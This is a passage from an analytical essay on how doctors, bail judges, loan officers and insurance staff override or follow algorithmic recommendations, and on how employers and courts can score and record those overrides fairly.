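AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their later rate of 36.3% was higher than their starting rate, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. Experienced doctors' results hardly changed. In Poland, the adjusted odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after AI was introduced. In Norway, the 95% intervals for the change in the odds of finding a polyp include falls of up to 24% among experienced doctors and 21% among the others, so a loss as large as the Polish one seems unlikely there.

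The two studies counted different growths, however. In the Norwegian study, every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill, especially among the beginners. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Both results could be right if reliance on AI is a habit that fades once doctors stop using it.

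Neither study recorded how often doctors noticed something the AI had missed or dismissed something it had wrongly marked. A clinic could find out by having a second doctor review recordings of some examinations without the AI's marks. The clinic could also switch the AI off for a random sample of patients, so it wouldn't mistake a decline in unaided detection for a change in the season or the patients.

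## Judges and employees whose overrides are monitored

In many American courts, an algorithm scores the risk that a newly arrested person will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommends release or detention. If a judge releases someone the algorithm would detain (a lenient override), she can find out whether he missed court or was arrested again. But if she detains someone the algorithm would release (a harsh override), nobody can find out what he would have done if released. A clinic can ask a second doctor to look for what an AI missed, but courts have no similar check for harsh overrides.

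McKay points out in *Who decides?* (2025) that loan officers have the same problem. A bank finds out when a borrower defaults, but not whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Known outcomes can therefore be used to score only lenient overrides, so no one can be embarrassed by an override that was too strict.

### Scoring judges when half the outcomes are missing

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. Because the algorithm recommended release far more often than detention, more than half of the overrides were decisions to detain, which left no outcome to score.

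Scoring only the lenient overrides would mislead the judges. The study's figures imply that about 29% of the high-risk defendants they released missed court or were arrested again. A judge who counted the other 71% as correct overrides would be pleased with her hit rate. But if most high-risk defendants attend court and aren't arrested again, a judge who released some at random would score about as well.

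Angelova and colleagues got round the missing outcomes by comparing judges. Defendants arrested at the same time and place get whichever judge is on duty, so the judges see similar defendants but release different shares of them. The method has four steps:

1. Take all defendants with risk scores at or below some cutoff. For each judge, find the share she released and the share of those who then got into trouble.
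2. Plot one share against the other, draw a line through the judges, and extend it to a release rate of 100%. The line's value there estimates how much misconduct there would have been if judges had released the whole group.
3. Repeat this for other cutoffs, to estimate the misconduct rate the algorithm would have produced at each release rate.
4. Compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate.

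The last step separates a judge's skill from her strictness by holding the number of releases fixed. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 14 of them commit misconduct. If the algorithm had released the 80 with the lowest scores, 11 would have. Her choice of whom to release led to three more cases of misconduct, whether or not 80 was the right number to release.

By this measure, about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, their choices raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though that figure has a standard error of 14 points.

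The method assumes that the extended line is accurate and that judges pursue the aim the law gives them, which is to release most people while limiting misconduct. Angelova and colleagues tested both assumptions. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm when the analysis relied less on the line. The share was 91% when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, so the weaker judges don't seem to have been accepting missed court dates to prevent violence. About a third of judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm, but these tended to be the more accurate judges, so concern for fairness doesn't explain the poor results either.

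### What set the better judges apart

The researchers classed a judge as weaker if there was at least a 90% chance that she did worse than the algorithm, and as better otherwise. The better group therefore includes some judges who probably did slightly worse than the algorithm.

The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar risk scores. Experience, political party and a law degree didn't distinguish them. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this was the only clear difference among the several background traits the researchers tested.

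The groups also used the algorithm's inputs, such as prior arrests, in much the same way. For each group, the researchers trained a program to imitate the judges' decisions from those inputs alone, and the two programs performed almost identically. The better judges outperformed the program that imitated them, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups therefore probably came from information the algorithm didn't use. The table shows some of the contrasts.

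| Information or event | Weaker judges, compared with better ones | Connection with misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No telephone number, or an address in another state | Released fewer of these defendants | Weak |
| Aggravating factors noted by court staff, such as a threat to a victim | Released more of these defendants | Predicts more misconduct |
| An unrelated defendant's arrest for a serious violent crime while on release | Released fewer people afterwards | No detectable fall in misconduct |

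The last row describes something like accidental feedback. After hearing such a case, weaker judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer defendants over their next four shifts, while better judges hardly changed. The judge usually hadn't released the violent defendant herself, so the case gave her little information about her own decisions. Across all judges, the extra detentions were mainly harsh overrides, and no outcome would ever show whether they had been necessary.

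### What to tell each group

Differences in skill between judges persist. A judge whose misconduct rate was predicted, from the first half of her cases, to be one point above the algorithm's was on average 0.69 points above it in the second half. But the judges averaged only about 600 cases each, and Angelova and colleagues consider the individual estimates generally too imprecise to identify how well each judge performs, even after shrinkage. A court that used these estimates to tell weaker judges to override less and better ones to carry on would misclassify some of them.

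A court could instead tell everyone to follow the algorithm. The weaker judges' decisions raised misconduct by 3.5 points and the better judges' lowered it by 1.5. For the overall average to be 2.4, the weaker group must have handled about 78% of cases. If all judges followed the algorithm's ranking, misconduct would fall by 2.4 points. If only the weaker ones did, it would fall by

0.78 × 3.5 = 2.7 points

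The single message would therefore achieve nearly 90% of the available reduction. A court that can't distinguish its better judges from its worse ones, and cares only about this measure, could justify sending it. But the message would also stop the overrides that beat the algorithm, so no one could learn from them. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving algorithms the information that better judges use, but nobody can identify that information once those judges have stopped using it.

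Feedback about kinds of information would avoid both problems. Every judge could learn that a missing telephone number is a poor reason to detain someone and that a documented threat deserves more weight. Weaker judges would have more to change than better judges, who could keep most of their overrides, and nobody would have to decide which judges belonged to which group.

For harsh overrides, a judge could see what happened to similar defendants whom her colleagues released. If 90 out of 100 returned to court without a new arrest, she would have a reason to reconsider, although she might have known something that set her own defendant apart.

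Angelova and colleagues propose giving judges regular feedback on the characteristics of released defendants who later committed misconduct. Judges would also need the same information about those who didn't. If half of the defendants who committed misconduct had no telephone, a judge can't tell whether lacking one predicts misconduct without knowing how many of the others had none. A list of failures alone might also provoke the kind of overreaction that followed violent cases. The researchers haven't tested whether any such feedback improves judges' choices.

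### Elections and detention recommendations

Voters also monitor judges, and they are more likely to hear about a crime by someone a judge released than about a harmless person kept in jail. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied this pressure in competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little.

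The researchers conclude that public scrutiny of this kind doesn't lead judges to use algorithms more effectively. The change does look more like caution than learning, since judges who had learned something would presumably have kept using it after the election. The misconduct result is weaker evidence. According to an appendix by Angelova and colleagues, the data covered 38,953 cases and 55 judges, of whom 17 faced re-election, and the algorithm recommended detention in only 20% of cases. Suppose judges released 10 percentage points fewer of those defendants, and 29% of the people they newly detained would have got into trouble. Misconduct across all cases would then fall by

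0.20 × 0.10 × 0.29 = 0.6 percentage points

Such a small change would be hard to detect, so the extra detentions may have prevented some misconduct. But for each additional person detained who would have committed misconduct, more than two would have behaved well if released.

### A recommendation that shares the blame

Recommendations can also make judges more lenient. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a Kentucky law of June 2011. Court officers there already scored defendants from 0 to 24 and could tell judges whether the risk was low, moderate or high. The law added a recommendation that judges not require money bail when the risk was low or moderate, meaning a score below 14. About 90% of defendants qualified, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32% of cases.

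The formula for the scores stayed the same, so better predictions couldn't explain any effect of the recommendation. Albright compared cases just below the cutoff with cases just above it, before and after the law. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimates that they had already been using it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this change, Albright finds that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cutoff.

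Albright proposes that a recommendation reduces the harm to the judge from an error. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, she can point out that the legislature recommended it. The results also fit other explanations. Judges had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* presents a model in which a recommendation becomes the default and departing from it carries a penalty. Judges may also have thought that the legislature wanted more releases. Albright's comparison shows that the recommendation mattered, but it can't fully separate these reasons.

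The number of overrides is a poor measure of judges' confidence in their own judgment, because some may follow a recommendation they disagree with for the protection it gives them. The people who set the cutoff also decide which choice gets that protection. Albright calculates that a cutoff below 4, instead of below 14, would have matched the judges' earlier practice.

### Asking for reasons only when people disagree

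Kentucky judges had to explain overriding a recommendation but not accepting one. Other official systems also put the burden on the person who disagrees. Call screeners in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to leave a high-scoring family uninvestigated. In California, SLO County Probation Department's *Probation Department Policy/Procedure Manual* requires a supervisor to approve a change to an offender's risk score and record the factors that support it.

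Such rules raise the hit rate at which an override is worthwhile for the reviewer herself. Let G be the gain from a right override and L the loss from a wrong one, as before, and let k be the personal cost of explaining it. If she weighs that cost equally with the others, she will override only when her chance of being right is above

(L + k) / (G + L)

If G and L are both 1 and k is 0.3, her threshold rises from 50% to 65%. She will stop making overrides that she expects to be right 60% of the time, even though they would help on average. Blaming her only for wrong overrides has a similar effect, because it increases L for her but not for the people her decision affects.

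The extra burden on overrides can be useful if reviewers are overconfident. If it discourages a reviewer from overriding unless they feel at least 65% sure, and they are right only half the time when they feel that sure, they will stop overriding at about the right point. Written reasons also help the person affected challenge the decision, help a supervisor notice prejudice, and help the reviewer learn from the outcome. These are strong arguments for asking for reasons, especially before someone loses their liberty. But they also apply when a reviewer accepts a recommendation, because a judge who detains someone on a mistaken recommendation owes that person an explanation too.

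An employer could ask reviewers to briefly explain every override and a random sample of acceptances. It could choose the sample before the reviewer decides, so that accepting the recommendation isn't a way to avoid explaining a decision. This would take more time, but it would reveal reviewers who accept recommendations without reading the file.

### What banks must track

Banks face some of the most explicit rules on overrides. European Union capital rules require banks that use their own rating models to document each override and who was responsible for it, then analyse how the loans performed, including for each responsible person. Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017), which reproduces the European Banking Authority's guidelines, notes that staff may override a rating's inputs as well as the rating itself. A log that records only changed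 ratings would miss an employee who alters an input to get the rating she wants.

A 2008 rule from Bahrain's central bank, published by Thomson Reuters, also covers altered inputs. It requires banks to name the people who approve overrides and to "separately track" how the overrides perform.

In 2011, American regulators advised banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track their results. In April 2026, they replaced that guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which advises banks to compare models' outputs with real outcomes but doesn't mention overrides. The new guidance isn't binding, and banks may still keep records of overrides, but it doesn't prompt them to check whether their staff improve on the model.

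A bank can't see how a refused loan would have performed. *Model Management Best Practices*, advice from the credit-scoring company FICO, suggests a partial solution for when staff refuse many applicants who scored above the cutoff. The bank can approve a small portion of them and see who repays. FICO also recommends giving each override a specific reason code rather than a vague one such as "miscellaneous".

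Suppose a repaid loan earns $500 and a default costs $4,500, so the bank should refuse applicants whose chance of default is above 10%. It approves a random 100 of the applicants its staff had refused, and 20 default. The true default rate is probably between 13% and 29%, so staff were right to refuse this group. The bank has lost $50,000 on the test but now has outcomes for overrides it previously couldn't score. A court can't as easily release a random sample of people whom a judge believes to be dangerous, so the comparison between judges is useful there.

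### Targets for agreement

Some employers monitor how closely employees follow the model instead of how their overrides turn out. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers at NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, wanted staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. The company said the algorithm was a guide and didn't decide coverage.

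A target like this leaves an employee almost no room to depart from the prediction after learning that a patient lives alone and can't yet climb the stairs. Like the score for unresolved AI warnings at Penda's clinics, it measures agreement rather than good judgment. If the predicted length of stay also influences when payment ends, the actual stay will tend to match the prediction, which will make the algorithm look accurate.

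The evidence on whether frequent overrides indicate poor judgment is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who often overrode hiring recommendations ended up with worse hires. Among the bail judges, however, override rates didn't distinguish better judges from weaker ones, and heavy overriders in the medication-alert studies were often right. An employer can examine someone's cases if their override count is unusually high, but it shouldn't set a target for overrides before it knows which ones are failing.

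### Records for learning and records for discipline

A reviewer learns most from a record that includes her doubtful overrides, her first judgments and her honest reasons. If she could lose a bonus or her job because of that record, she has an incentive to make only safe overrides, adjust her first judgments to match the model's, and write reasons that would satisfy an investigator. This effect isn't inevitable. The pharmaceutical managers kept overriding even though their bonuses depended partly on the accuracy of their forecasts, but their employer didn't reward them for agreeing with the program.

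There is also a good case for accountability. Bail judges can go years without noticing that they are jailing people unnecessarily, and the weaker ones tended to stay weaker. Private feedback does little for defendants if judges ignore it. The public has a claim to know how officials use their power, and an employer that discovers a dangerous pattern can't keep it confidential merely because the pattern turned up in a training record. Angelova and colleagues ask how to constrain the least skilled decision-makers when they can't learn from the most skilled.

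An employer can meet many of these demands by keeping two records. The learning record would belong mainly to the reviewer and contain individual cases, including those she found difficult. The accountability record would cover a longer period and a random sample of her overrides and acceptances. Independent people would judge these cases without knowing what she or the model had decided. The record would count harmful acceptances as well as harmful overrides, so that following the model wouldn't automatically protect her. Before penalizing her, the employer would need enough cases for a reliable score and should let her explain what she knew at the time. The employer should also say in advance when it may open the learning record, such as after evidence of serious harm, because reviewers who find out later will stop being candid in it.
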